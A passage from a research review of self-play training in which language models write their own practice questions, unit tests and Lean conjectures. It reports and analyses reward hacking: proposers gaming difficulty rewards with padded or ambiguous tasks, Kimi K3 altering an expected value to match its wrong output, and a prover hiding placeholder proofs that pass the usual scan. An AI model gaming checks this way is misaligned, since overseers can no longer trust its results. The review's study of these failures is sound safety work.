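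Lu and colleagues also found questions with more than one correct answer, a fault that unrelated documents are less likely to catch. Starting from the answer "Otis Williams", the proposer wrote only "Temptations singer". The group had many singers, but the retrieved documents were mostly about Williams, so the question could pass the check. In the two printed attempts with open search, the solver answered "David Ruffin" once and "Otis Williams" once. If the other attempts split the same way, the ambiguous question would earn the proposer about half the maximum reward. Lu and colleagues give examples of such questions but don't say how many entered training.

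Penalising faulty questions can backfire. When Lu and colleagues deducted 0.1 for each question that failed the filters, instead of giving it 0, the share of valid questions fell towards zero. They attribute this to a feedback loop in which the penalty made the proposer's output more random, which led to more failures and more penalties. The solver's training reward kept rising because it was training on a stock of old questions, so the failure was not visible in the reward curve. Absolute Zero deducts a full point for invalid programs and trained successfully. The different outcomes may partly be explained by the fact that Lu and colleagues' proposer wrote only one question per answer, so the update had no better question about the same answer to compare it with.

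Training the proposer seems to have helped more here than in R-Zero or Absolute Zero. Training only the solver role raised the average over all seven tests from 41.5 to 44.2, and training both roles raised it to 49.5. But better questions may explain only part of the difference, because training the proposer also gives the model practice at searching. Training the model only as a proposer raised its score on general questions from 48.2 to 57.3 but lowered its multi-hop score from 36.5 to 30.0.

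### Unit tests written by the proposer

For programming, *Self-Questioning Language Models* has the proposer write a simple problem about a list of whole numbers, along with five unit tests, each giving an input and the expected output. The solver's reward is the fraction of tests its program passes. The proposer's reward is 1 if the program passes some but not all tests, and 0 otherwise.

For mathematics, the same paper rejects letting the proposer supply the answer. Both roles use the same model, so the proposer's answer is no more trustworthy than the solver's. For programming, the proposer does write the tests, on the grounds that testing a program is easier than writing one. Testing is easier once the tests exist, but the proposer has to work out each expected output itself and can make mistakes.

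One such mistake can earn a worthless question full reward. Suppose the problem is to add up the even numbers in a list, and the proposer writes five tests. Four are right. The fifth has the input 3, 4, 6, for which the answer is 10, but the proposer adds all three numbers and writes 13.

| Wrong tests out of five | Score of a correct program | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
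| 4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

If a solver always writes correct programs, the proposer earns no reward for any sound problem. It can still earn reward, but only from problems that mix right and wrong tests.

A single wrong test does less damage to the solver. If all the solver's programs are correct, they all score 0.8, so GRPO makes no update. The danger is greater when the tests share a misreading. If the proposer computes the expected outputs by adding up the numbers in even *positions*, a program with the same misreading passes all five tests and a correct one may pass none, so training favours the misreading.

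This incentive follows from the formula, but it is unknown whether the proposer exploited it. The paper doesn't report how many tests were wrong, and it acknowledges that nothing checks whether the questions are reasonable or relevant. Its examples do show the problems becoming more interesting, from squaring every number in a list to, after 20 steps, finding the longest stretch without repeats.

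The 3-billion-parameter coding model's accuracy on 123 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, rose from 32.0% to 39.1%, or about nine more problems, averaged over three runs. The 39.1% is probably too high, because it uses the best test score reached during 100 training steps instead of the final score. Accuracy was 34.3% when the proposer was never updated, 39.1% with updates every five steps, and 32.4% with updates every ten. With so few problems and such an uneven pattern, it isn't clear that training the proposer helped.

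### Testing the tests

A proposer can also supply evidence that its tests work. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to agents that use software tools to make calculations, browse websites, and serve shop or airline customers. The proposer first explores the environment, for example by looking up a customer's orders. It then writes an instruction, a program that checks the result, an example solution, and three failure cases, which are plausible attempts that should not pass.

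A task is kept only if the code runs, the example solution passes the check, and all three failure cases fail it. If a task doesn't meet these requirements, the proposer sees the error and can revise the task. Zhou and colleagues applied the requirements one at a time to tasks that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model proposed for the shop. One of the researchers then hand-labelled 50 attempts at the surviving tasks from each version.

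| Requirement | Tasks that survive | What the hand labels showed |
|---|---|---|
| The checking program runs | 47.7% | Many impossible tasks |
| The example solution also passes | 9.5% | Fewer impossible tasks, more wrong attempts accepted |
| The failure cases also fail | 5.2% | No wrong attempts accepted, but many tasks still lack information |

The second step made lenient checking programs a bigger problem, because an example solution easily passes a program that accepts almost anything. Suppose 5 of every 100 checking programs are this lenient, and the proposer's solutions pass the other 95 only 15% of the time. About 19 of the 100 tasks survive, close to the real proportion of one in five, and 5 of those have lenient checks, so the lenient share rises from 5% to 26%.

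The failure cases counter this by requiring the checking program to reject something. They eliminated every wrong acceptance among the 50 labelled attempts, such as accepting an attempt in which the agent returned an item that the customer wanted to exchange. With a sample that small, the true rate of wrong acceptances could still be as high as 6%.

People write lenient tests too. In the airline benchmark that Zhou and colleagues used for evaluation, an agent could pass 40% of the tasks by doing nothing, so they removed those tasks.

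The main remaining fault was missing information. For example, "Help me return one of my latest orders" doesn't identify the order. The task still passes every filter, because the proposer has already chosen which order is correct, so its example solution can return that order and its failure cases can return others.

In this system, such a task mostly wastes effort, because the main experiments train the solver only on attempts that passed the check and never train the proposer. Rewarding the proposer for difficulty would encourage more such tasks. If the customer has three recent orders and the solver picks one at random, it succeeds a third of the time. With eight attempts and no reward for total failure, the task would receive a reward of about 0.63. Zhou and colleagues didn't train a proposer this way, so this effect is a prediction.

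After the model trained on 800 of its own tasks per environment, its average success rate on existing test tasks rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. More than half of the gain came from web browsing, where the success rate rose from 16.2% to 44.9%, while the airline score rose by only 1.7 points. An earlier method, in which the model proposed tasks without exploring and judged its own success, averaged 12.9%.

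Another comparison suggests that reliable checking explains much of that gap. Zhou and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a larger one, using all of the larger model's attempts whether or not they passed. Training on the earlier method's tasks then gave 30.1% and training on the new ones gave 32.2%, so the new tasks' lead shrank from 10.6 points to 2.1. The larger model may also have coped better with vague instructions, so the checks may not explain the whole change.

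Strict filtering discards about 95% of proposals, so each usable task takes about 20 proposals to produce, and the solver needs many different tasks. With only 200 calculation tasks, extra attempts at each raised success on those tasks but slightly lowered it on the test. The shop tasks that survived filtering were also more alike in difficulty than the originals when the 8-billion-parameter model wrote them, but not when a 70-billion-parameter model did.

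### Shared mistakes and cheating

An example solution and a checking program can agree because both contain the same mistake. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) documents this in models that wrote and tested engineering simulations. In 71 cases, or 28.5% of the failed submissions analysed, the code and its reference calculations shared an error or an unchecked assumption. Kimi K3 misread a material property the same way in its program and in its expected results. On another task, it replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its program's wrong output. These models were checking their own work, not writing training tasks, but the same weakness would let a faulty task pass a check that its example solution satisfies its test.

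Search Self-Play came from a team at Alibaba, and several of Zhou's co-authors worked at Meta. Both papers report experiments on openly available models and don't document how either company trains its commercial ones, so we can't tell from them how many faulty tasks enter training at the leading laboratories.

If those laboratories use their own models to write or check tasks, the models' tendency to cheat could matter too. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A low rate in one set of tests may not carry over to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents built on six leading models that work passing the visible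 tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round.

Both measured agents doing tasks, so it is only a conjecture that a model inclined to exploit loopholes would also leave them in tests it writes or miss them in tests it checks. There is more direct evidence about how rewarded cheating affects the model being trained. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. A lenient test can therefore do more harm than an impossible task, because it rewards the solver for cheating.

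## Theorem proving: correct proofs of useless theorems

Formal mathematics avoids faulty answer keys and lenient tests. Lean is a programming language in which people write theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic.

A proposer working in Lean writes only a conjecture, which is a statement to prove. It supplies no answer key because the statement determines which proofs are correct. The solver can't prove a false conjecture, but a conjecture with a correct proof can still be worthless as practice.

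*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) describes an early system of this kind. Its proposer starts from a theorem, its proof and a lemma used in that proof, and learns to write related theorems that the solver can barely prove. Chen and Li (2026) write in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* that Dong and Ma had to add filters to remove inelegant, needlessly complicated conjectures. Chen and Li also mention that the conjectures of Minimo, which learns to prove theorems from scratch, grew longer instead of deeper. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that STP's conjectures tend to cluster on a few topics even when the starting theorems are varied.

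### A judge of relevance and clarity

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a proposer rewarded only for difficulty will eventually exploit that reward. Its system, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third role, the Guide, which scores each conjecture's relevance and clarity. All three roles start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write Lean proofs.

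The goal is to prove as many of the 3,323 target theorems as possible. They come from a large collection of mathematics problems translated automatically into Lean. Bailey and colleagues removed the easy ones and any that a stronger prover could disprove, then used GPT-5 mini to remove others that looked unprovable. Some false theorems may remain, so nobody knows the highest possible score.

Each round has four steps:

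1. For every target theorem that the solver hasn't yet proved, the proposer writes one simpler conjecture that should help with it.
2. The solver attempts every target and every conjecture eight times, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for problems that it solved in at most half of its attempts.
4. The proposer trains on a reward that multiplies a difficulty score by the Guide's score.

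The difficulty score is Absolute Zero's 1 − *s*, except that it also drops to zero if the conjecture is among the easiest 30% in the batch. The Guide's score is

$$R_{\text{guide}} = \max(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy}))$$

Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5, and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the conjecture includes assumptions that its proof doesn't need, and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, the score is zero. The maximum score is 8.

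The starting model followed instructions badly and gave a readable score only 54.7% of the time. Bailey and colleagues trained the Guide on 2,048 well-formatted examples from GPT-4.1 mini, which raised that figure to above 99%. They then froze the Guide, so it never adapts to the proposer.

### Two conjectures with the same solve rate

Suppose the target theorem states that, for all positive numbers *a*, *b* and *c*,

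$$\frac{a^2}{b} + \frac{b^2}{c} + \frac{c^2}{a} \ge a + b + c$$

One useful conjecture is that $a^2/b \ge 2a - b$ for all positive *a* and *b*. It holds because $(a-b)^2$ is never negative. Applying it to each of the three fractions and adding the results proves the target.

A second conjecture adds three irrelevant alternatives to the same claim: "$a^2/b \ge 2a - b$, or $a + b = c$, or $c^2 < a$, or $abc = 7$". It is also true because an "or" statement needs only one true part.

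Suppose the solver proves each conjecture in two of eight attempts, and neither is among the easiest in its batch. Both then have a difficulty score of 0.75.

| Conjecture | Relevance | Complexity | Redundancy | Guide's score | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The inequality alone | 5 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| The inequality or three irrelevant alternatives | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are the scores a Guide would give if it applied the rubric correctly. Without the Guide, the two conjectures would earn the same reward. *CompassPlay* addresses the same weakness by estimating a task's training value from its effect on the solver.

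### What the proposer writes without the Guide

Bailey and colleagues ran the system for about 200 rounds, generating more than six billion tokens. They also ran a version that rewarded the proposer only for difficulty. After about four million model outputs, roughly half the length of the main run, the share of that version's conjectures with "or" in their conclusions rose above 80%, compared with under 10% of the target theorems. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the normal length. With the Guide, both measures stayed close to those of the target theorems.

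The degenerate proposer also produced many more conjectures that the solver could prove and train on, but the solver proved fewer of the target theorems.

"Or" statements fit the difficulty reward well for two likely reasons. First, adding an alternative can never make a true statement false but may make a false one true, and a false conjecture gets no reward. Second, the extra alternatives can act as decoys. If only one of a statement's five parts is provable and the solver picks a part at random, it succeeds about a fifth of the time and the proposer gets a reward of 0.8. The proposer can therefore adjust the difficulty by adding or removing parts, without finding any new mathematics. Bailey and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it would account for both the "or" conclusions and the larger supply of provable conjectures.

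Lean's checks can't prevent this, because the proofs can all be correct and the solve rates accurate even when the conjectures do little to help the model prove the targets.

### How much the Guide helped

Bailey and colleagues tracked the share of target theorems that the solver had proved at least once. They fitted an S-shaped curve to this share to estimate the ceiling each version would approach with unlimited training.

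| Version | Proposer sees an unsolved target | Proposer trained | Guide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | yes | yes | yes | ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | yes | yes | no | ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | yes | no | no | below both, above plain reinforcement learning |
| No conditioning on targets | no | yes | no | no gain over plain reinforcement learning |

The Guide raised the ceiling by 1.6 points, or about 53 theorems. Refitting the full system's curve on random halves of its data gave ceilings with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences smaller than that. The gain exceeds 1.1 points, but if the ceiling without the Guide is equally uncertain, the difference between the two has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, as large as the gain. Refitting also doesn't measure how much the result would vary between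 training runs.

The full system stayed ahead throughout training, which suggests the benefit is real. However, an early lead carries forward on a cumulative curve, so successive points aren't independent. The evidence that the Guide kept conjectures readable is much stronger than the evidence that it helped the solver prove more theorems.

Showing the proposer an unsolved theorem seems to have mattered more than the Guide. Bailey and colleagues report a ceiling 7% higher for the full system than for plain reinforcement learning, which trains only on the targets. If they mean percentage points, plain reinforcement learning has a ceiling of about 60%, and the version without the Guide achieves more than three-quarters of the gain. Without the targets or the Guide, the proposer wrote many difficult conjectures, but they brought no improvement.

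Freezing the proposer also prevents it from learning to exploit the difficulty reward. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, uses a fixed model to write its practice problems. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, the solver soon mastered what the frozen proposer could write, and the supply of useful conjectures shrank. A trained proposer did better even without the Guide, so training the proposer on an exploitable reward was better than not training it, at least over this many rounds.

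The cumulative measure counts a theorem as solved forever once the solver has proved it, so it can't fall even if the solver gets worse. It can show that useless conjectures slowed progress, but not whether they damaged abilities the solver already had. For the full system, Bailey and colleagues also measured how many targets the solver could prove given eight fresh attempts at each, and that number rose steadily.

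The full system also proved close to 10%, or roughly 130, of the 1,346 targets that plain reinforcement learning never solved. This comparison favours the full system, because it ran for about eight million outputs and plain reinforcement learning for about four million. The set also includes only targets that one run of plain reinforcement learning failed to prove, so a second run would probably solve a few by luck.

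With enough training, the 7-billion-parameter solver proved more of the targets than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover did in four attempts at each. That is impressive for a small model, but the solver had trained on these theorems for many rounds. The full system also overtook STP after about one million outputs. That comparison can't isolate the Guide's effect, because the two systems also train their solvers differently.

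### When the solver loses variety

The proposer's reward depends on the solver proving a conjecture in some attempts and failing in others. Bailey and colleagues tested what happens when this variation disappears by training the solver with CISPO, which compares the answers in a group much as GRPO does. The solver's outputs soon became nearly identical across attempts, so it tended to prove a conjecture every time or never.

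That left the proposer with almost no reward to learn from. The fitted ceiling was essentially the same as with CISPO alone, even though the Guide was still in place. The method in step 3, which trains only on correct proofs of harder problems, kept the solver's outputs varied.

A proposer can therefore stop learning both when it exploits its rewards and when they disappear. Bailey and colleagues suggest that CISPO might still work with an added reward for variety or a penalty for moving away from the original model, but they did not test either.

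### Could the proposer exploit the Guide?

Bailey and colleagues developed the Guide's rubric during a long test run, repeatedly reading the generated conjectures, identifying flaws and changing the Guide's instructions to penalise them. The method is therefore less self-guided than its name suggests. The rubric penalises complex conclusions with many "or" clauses, so the absence of such conclusions mainly shows that the proposer responded to the penalty.

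A proposer could satisfy the rubric without writing better mathematics. It could take the padded conjecture from the example above and move the irrelevant alternatives into the assumptions:

> Suppose $a + b \ne c$, $c^2 \ge a$ and $abc \ne 7$. Then $a^2/b \ge 2a - b$.

The new version is logically equivalent to the "or" statement, but its conclusion is simple. The Guide should deduct only one point for the unnecessary assumptions, which raises the score from 0 to 7. It might not earn the same difficulty score, because it shows the solver which part to prove and so might be easier.

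A theorem can also be useless because its assumptions contradict each other. Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion from "*x* is greater than 3 and less than 2". The proof needs both assumptions, so the rubric doesn't count either as redundant. Such a conjecture can look suitably difficult if the solver finds the contradiction only some of the time.

Even an honest conjecture can score well without being useful. A clear, nontrivial statement with no connection to the target gets 1 point for relevance, 2 for simplicity and 1 for having no redundant assumptions. This total of 4 is half the maximum, and a high difficulty score could raise the statement's reward above that of a relevant but easier conjecture.

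These are possible exploits, and Bailey and colleagues do not report that the proposer found them. The Guide's average score stayed high throughout training, but a successful exploit would also score highly, so the score can't show whether the proposer found one. The counts of "or" clauses and the length measurements can't show this either, because they cover only conclusions and would miss complexity hidden in the assumptions.

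Progress on the targets is more independent evidence. Bailey and colleagues examined the last 300 theorems the solver proved. As the solver got closer to proving each one, more of the conjectures written for that theorem became suitable for training. This would happen if the conjectures were useful stepping stones, but also if the solver were just getting better at that kind of mathematics, which would help it prove both the conjectures and the target.

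Bailey and colleagues accept that a frozen Guide probably won't be enough for the hardest problems, because what makes a conjecture useful will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the Guide to favour conjectures that soon lead to a proof of their target. This would tie the Guide's scores to results, but the proposer could then influence how the Guide changes during training.

### What formal verification guarantees

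*Propose, Solve, Verify* reaches a more optimistic conclusion, describing formal verification as a "sound, non-exploitable training signal". Its proposer writes specifications for programs in the Rust language. The solver writes a program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a tool called Verus checks both. Unlike unit tests, which cover only particular inputs, the proof covers every input the specification allows.

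In these experiments, training on model-written specifications helped only when the model's programs were verified. After training on only its verified programs, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 65.6% of a set of 274 specifications on its first attempt. It solved 31.8% after training on all its programs, right or wrong, and 34.5% without any model-written specifications.

But the guarantee covers only what the specification requires. If a specification for sorting a list requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The system also checks whether each new specification compiles, but this doesn't test whether the specification is useful, so a trivial one will pass.

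This system may also have avoided the problem that Bailey and colleagues found because nobody trained its proposer with a reward. The proposer instead receives 12 existing specifications, usually labelled by difficulty, and an instruction to write a new one that is easy, medium, hard or impossible. This controlled difficulty only loosely, since specifications meant to be easy had an average solve rate of 0.55, compared with 0.36 for those meant to be hard. Removing the labels lowered the result from 65.6% to 60.2%, and always showing the same examples lowered it to 55.0%. Because the proposer was never rewarded for difficulty, the experiment can't show that such a reward would be safe.

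The claim that the signal can't be exploited therefore holds for answers as long as the checker works, but it doesn't cover a reward for choosing questions.

Pu and colleagues' finding that a strict gate is enough for stability concerns only whether the solver's accuracy collapses. Bailey and colleagues' version without a Guide still had an effective gate, because the solver trained only on proofs that Lean had accepted. That version didn't collapse, and it beat plain reinforcement learning, but it spent more and more of its practice on convoluted statements that did little to help it solve the target problems.

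Even the guarantee about answers depends on how developers run the checker. Lean lets a user write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and a normal evaluation rejects any submission that contains it. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Bodla and Yang (2026) found that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B sometimes wrote proofs that depended on this placeholder without containing the word. These proofs compiled and passed the usual scan for "sorry". Bodla and Yang caught them by having Lean list every unproved assumption behind each theorem.

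They tested the model on 659 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. With 128 attempts per problem, it appeared to solve 18, but 8 of those solutions relied on the placeholder. A search method that used the compiler's results as rewards raised the apparent total to 44, of which 19 were invalid. Bodla and Yang don't attribute the exploit to the search method, since ordinary sampling produced it too.

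Bailey and colleagues started from the same model and used the same version of Lean, 4.15.0, so some of their proofs could have this flaw. The number may be small, because Bodla and Yang found no invalid successes on three other benchmarks, including an easier set of competition problems. But Bodla and Yang tested a model with fixed weights, and reinforcement learning would make such an exploit more common if the evaluator rewarded it. That is a good reason to check the underlying assumptions during training as well as at the end.

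### Why conjectures can multiply without getting deeper

Chen and Li explain mathematically how a system can prove more and more theorems while learning little that is new. They model all theorems as points in a network, where two theorems are neighbours if every solver of the kind under study has similar success rates on both. The proposer moves from known theorems to their neighbours.

Suppose training gives the solver a success rate of at least *p* on nearly all the theorems it has practised. Its success rates on neighbouring theorems differ by at most *p*/2, so it can prove a neighbour of one of those theorems at least *p*/2 of the time. It can find proofs of the neighbours by repeated attempts, train on those proofs and then move on to the next set of neighbours.

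How fast this works depends on how well connected the network is. For the simplest proposer, which picks a neighbour at random, Chen and Li assume that at least a fraction 1/κ of the connections from any finite group of theorems lead outside the group. With perfect training, their guaranteed minimum then grows each round by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1 - 1/(2\kappa^2)}\right)^2$$

If half of the connections lead outside, κ is 2 and the minimum grows by 31% per round. If only a tenth do, κ is 10 and the minimum grows by 1%. Growth is exponential in both cases but can be very slow.

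Proving a large number of theorems is also a poor goal by itself, because a solver can keep adding to the count by proving longer and longer arithmetic statements. Chen and Li suspect that this is related to the artificial conjectures in real systems. They propose favouring theorems that open up different parts of the network.

Random steps can be inefficient in dense clusters. Suppose a cluster contains 1,000 closely related theorems, each connected to all the others and to three theorems in other clusters. A proposer that picks neighbours at random leaves the cluster about once every 334 steps on average. Before it leaves, it can produce hundreds of new conjectures whose proofs all need much the same idea.

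To measure diversity, Chen and Li start from a random theorem in the training data and take τ random steps through the network. If $q_\tau(x)$ is the chance of ending at theorem *x*, the diversity of the training data is

$$\text{Div}_\tau = \frac{1}{\sum_x q_\tau(x)^2 / \pi(x)}$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the share of time that an endless random walk would spend at *x*. In a network of *N* theorems where this share is the same for all of them, a walk that spreads evenly over *m* theorems gives a diversity of *m*/*N*.

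For example, suppose a network has two equal clusters, and τ is long enough for a walk to spread through one cluster but too short for it to leave. Six training theorems have a diversity of about one half if they all come from one cluster, and about 1 if three come from each. Chen and Li prove that higher diversity raises the guaranteed number of theorems within τ steps of something the solver can prove.

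The improved proposer chooses among neighbours to maximise this diversity. It treats the many neighbours inside the cluster as roughly one direction and each neighbour outside as a separate one. In the 1,000-theorem cluster, it would leave about three-quarters of the time instead of 0.3%, if the clusters connect to each other in a regular pattern.

The theory fits one of Bailey and colleagues' results well. A proposer that never saw the target theorems could supply endless provable conjectures without bringing the solver any closer to proving the targets. But the theory doesn't fully explain the large number of "or" statements, because Chen and Li's basic proposer moves at random and has no reward to exploit, whereas Bailey and colleagues' proposer changed as it was rewarded for difficulty.

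Chen and Li prove their results without testing the method on a real theorem prover. They also assume that the proposer can find a theorem's neighbours, which is hard when neighbours are defined by how every possible solver would perform. They suggest learning the similarity between theorems from examples, but a trained proposer might then find weaknesses in the learned measure.

Diversity is also different from usefulness. The Guide favours conjectures that lead towards particular unsolved theorems, while Chen and Li's measure rewards reaching any new region, even one nobody cares about. Their measure might even favour some statements the Guide rejects. For example, a conjecture that joins an algebra problem and a geometry problem with "or" could be a neighbour of theorems in both areas, and so look like a valuable bridge between them.

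## Choosing questions by how much they help on trusted problems

The most direct test of a practice question is whether the solver improves after training on it. Measuring this requires a *reference set* of problems whose answers the developers already trust. If the proposer's reward depends on the solver's progress on those problems, a broken or trivial question should earn little, even if its solve rate looks ideal.

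*Skill Self-Play* (2026) trains AI agents on tasks they write. A quality filter like the one it uses can remove ill-posed tasks but may let useless ones through. A reward for progress addresses both problems. Measuring progress takes a lot of compute, so developers have looked for substitutes that need less.

### The size of the training signal

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, use the size of the training signal as a substitute for progress. Their method doesn't write questions. It picks them from existing categories, such as the five difficulty levels of MATH. Each category *c* has a running score *Q*(*c*), and after each training step the method updates the score for every category it used:

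$$Q_{\text{new}}(c) = \alpha\, r(c) + (1-\alpha)\, Q_{\text{old}}(c)$$

Here *r*(*c*) is the average absolute value of the advantages, and α sets how quickly old results lose weight. The chance of drawing the next question from category *c* is proportional to $e^{Q(c)/\tau}$, so a smaller τ concentrates training on the highest-scoring categories.

With right-or-wrong grading and GRPO, this reward depends only on the solve rate *s*. A correct answer has an advantage of $(1-s)/\sqrt{s(1-s)}$ and a wrong one has $-s/\sqrt{s(1-s)}$. Weighting their sizes by how often each occurs gives

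$$r = 2\sqrt{s(1-s)}$$

This value is 1 at a solve rate of one half and 0.6 at a solve rate of 0.9, so the method is another way to favour questions of medium difficulty.

This selection method helped a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model more than a 7-billion one. On arithmetic puzzles harder than those in training, the smaller model scored 54.2%, against 47.9% with random selection, while the larger one scored 55.5% against 56.6%. On the 2024 AIME, the smaller model scored 10.0% against 7.5%, a difference of less than one problem out of 30. All these scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they are probably somewhat too high.

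Noisy grading could mislead this method, as it could other methods that reward medium difficulty, because the score measures how much a question changes the model but not in which direction. If the evaluator grades one category by coin flip, that category keeps a reward near 1, while a correctly graded category with a solve rate of 0.9 gets 0.6. With τ = 0.2, the method would draw from the coin-flip category about seven times as often.

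Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *GradAlign*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the DAPO problems, but graded half of them by coin flip. They compared four ways of choosing which problems to train on. One calculates the update each problem would cause and keeps the problems whose updates are closest in direction to the update from a small trusted set, in this case the 2022 AMC contest.

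| Problems chosen by | Coin-flip share at the start | Coin-flip share at step 100 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve rate closest to 50% | 81.8% | 87.1% | 15.2% |
| Chance | 50% | 50% | 37.2% |
| Agreement with other training problems | 33.5% | 47.5% | 39.1% |
| Agreement with trusted problems | 17.8% | 29.9% | 44.4% |

Choosing problems of medium difficulty was far worse than choosing at random. Comparing updates with those from the trusted set filtered out most of the coin-flip problems, because random grading produces updates with no consistent direction. But the filter weakened during training, and by step 100 nearly a third of the chosen problems were noise.

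Coin flips may also be the easiest kind of noise to detect. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect evaluators, distinguishes random flips from wrong labels that follow the model's own errors. The coin-flip experiment doesn't show that a trusted set would filter out the second kind. The trusted-set method's advantage was also smaller on ordinary problems collected from the web, where the method averaged 47.1% on the tests and random selection averaged 45.0%.

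### Training a copy of the solver

In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) describe SOAR, a system that measures progress by training the solver on the questions. They designed it for problems so hard that the solver almost never succeeds, which leaves ordinary reinforcement learning with almost no correct answers to reinforce. They gathered competition problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts, used half as the reference set and kept the other half for testing. The proposer and solver both start as copies of this model.

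1. The proposer writes several groups of 64 questions, with answers.
2. Four copies of the solver train on each group for ten steps.
3. Each copy attempts 64 problems from the reference set. The group's reward is the copies' average gain in accuracy over the current solver.
4. The proposer trains on these rewards, with all 64 questions in a group receiving the same one. The system then discards the trained copies.

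When the average reward over three rounds exceeds one percentage point, the system keeps one of the trained copies as the new solver and measures later gains against it. One point is less than one problem out of 64, so the reward would be very noisy without the repeated training runs.

The proposer never sees the reference problems, and nothing checks the answers it writes. Sundaram and colleagues tested each finished proposer by having it write 128 questions, then training fresh solvers on those questions and the hard problems. They compared SOAR with a proposer whose reward was 1 − *s*, or zero if every attempt failed. The table shows the share of test problems that the solver got right at least once in 32 attempts, with the standard deviation across runs. HARP is another collection of competition problems.

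| Practice added to the hard problems | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 ± 2.6 | 8.2 ± 1.0 |
| Questions from a proposer rewarded for difficulty | 14.1 ± 7.5 | 9.6 ± 2.1 |
| Questions from a proposer rewarded for progress | 19.1 ± 3.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 |
| 128 human-written MATH problems | 21.8 ± 0.9 | 11.9 ± 0.9 |

The self-written questions came close to matching the human-written ones, but the solver was still weak. Its accuracy with a single attempt at each MATH test problem was 1.6%, compared with 0.5% without the extra practice.

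The difficulty reward did badly partly because it was unreliable. Sundaram and colleagues trained three proposers with it, and one of them wrote questions that led to little or no progress on any test set. The proposers' questions also became less varied. By one measure of diversity, a set of 128 contained the equivalent of about 11 distinct questions, compared with 35 for the untrained model and 32 to 35 for proposers rewarded for progress. With so few proposers, though, the size of the average difference is uncertain.

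The progress-trained proposers wrote fewer questions with correct answers than the difficulty-trained ones (36.5% against 55.5%, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5), but more well-posed questions (70.0% against 63.5%). Sundaram and colleagues conclude that, for a solver that is stuck, a question's structure matters more than a correct answer. This fits R-Zero, where the solver kept improving while many of its labels were wrong. But wrong answers can do little harm to a solver that already fails nearly every problem, so the result may not hold for a stronger one.

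The main drawback is the amount of compute required. Each SOAR run used 32 high-end GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, to train a 3-billion-parameter model. The reward is also coarse, because a useless question in a good group gets the same reward as the most helpful one.

### Estimating progress without training

*CompassPlay* replaces the trial training runs with a calculation for each question. Let θ stand for all the solver's weights and *L*(θ) for its loss on the reference problems, which falls as the correct solutions become more probable. The gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ lists how fast this loss rises as each weight increases. A candidate question with a verified solution has its own gradient, *g*, and one small training step on it would change the weights from θ to θ − η*g*, where η is the step size. For a small enough step, the reference loss changes almost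 in a straight line:

$$L(\theta - \eta g) \approx L(\theta) - \eta\,(g \cdot g_{\text{ref}})$$

The fall in reference loss is therefore about η times the inner product of the two gradients, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. This calculation gives each question its own score without any trial training.

For example, suppose a model has only two weights, currently 4 and 3, and its reference loss is half the sum of their squares. The loss is 12.5 and its gradient is (4, 3). The table shows what a training step of size 0.1 would do with three candidate questions.

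| Question | Gradient | Inner product | Estimated fall in loss | Actual fall | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6) | 5 | 0.5 | 0.495 | 1 |
| B | (6, −3) | 15 | 1.5 | 1.275 | 0.45 |
| C | (−3, 4) | 0 | 0 | −0.125 | 0 |

The estimate is nearly exact for the short step that A causes and less accurate for the longer ones. Question C appears neutral but slightly raises the loss.

The inner product ranks B first because its gradient is long, even though most of B's step goes sideways. A proposer could exploit this by writing questions that produce large gradients, such as ones whose correct answers the solver finds very surprising. *CompassPlay* therefore rewards the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which divides out their lengths:

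$$\cos(g, g_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

The cosine ranks A first. It estimates the effect of one step less accurately, because B lowers the loss most, but the proposer can't raise the cosine by making gradients longer.

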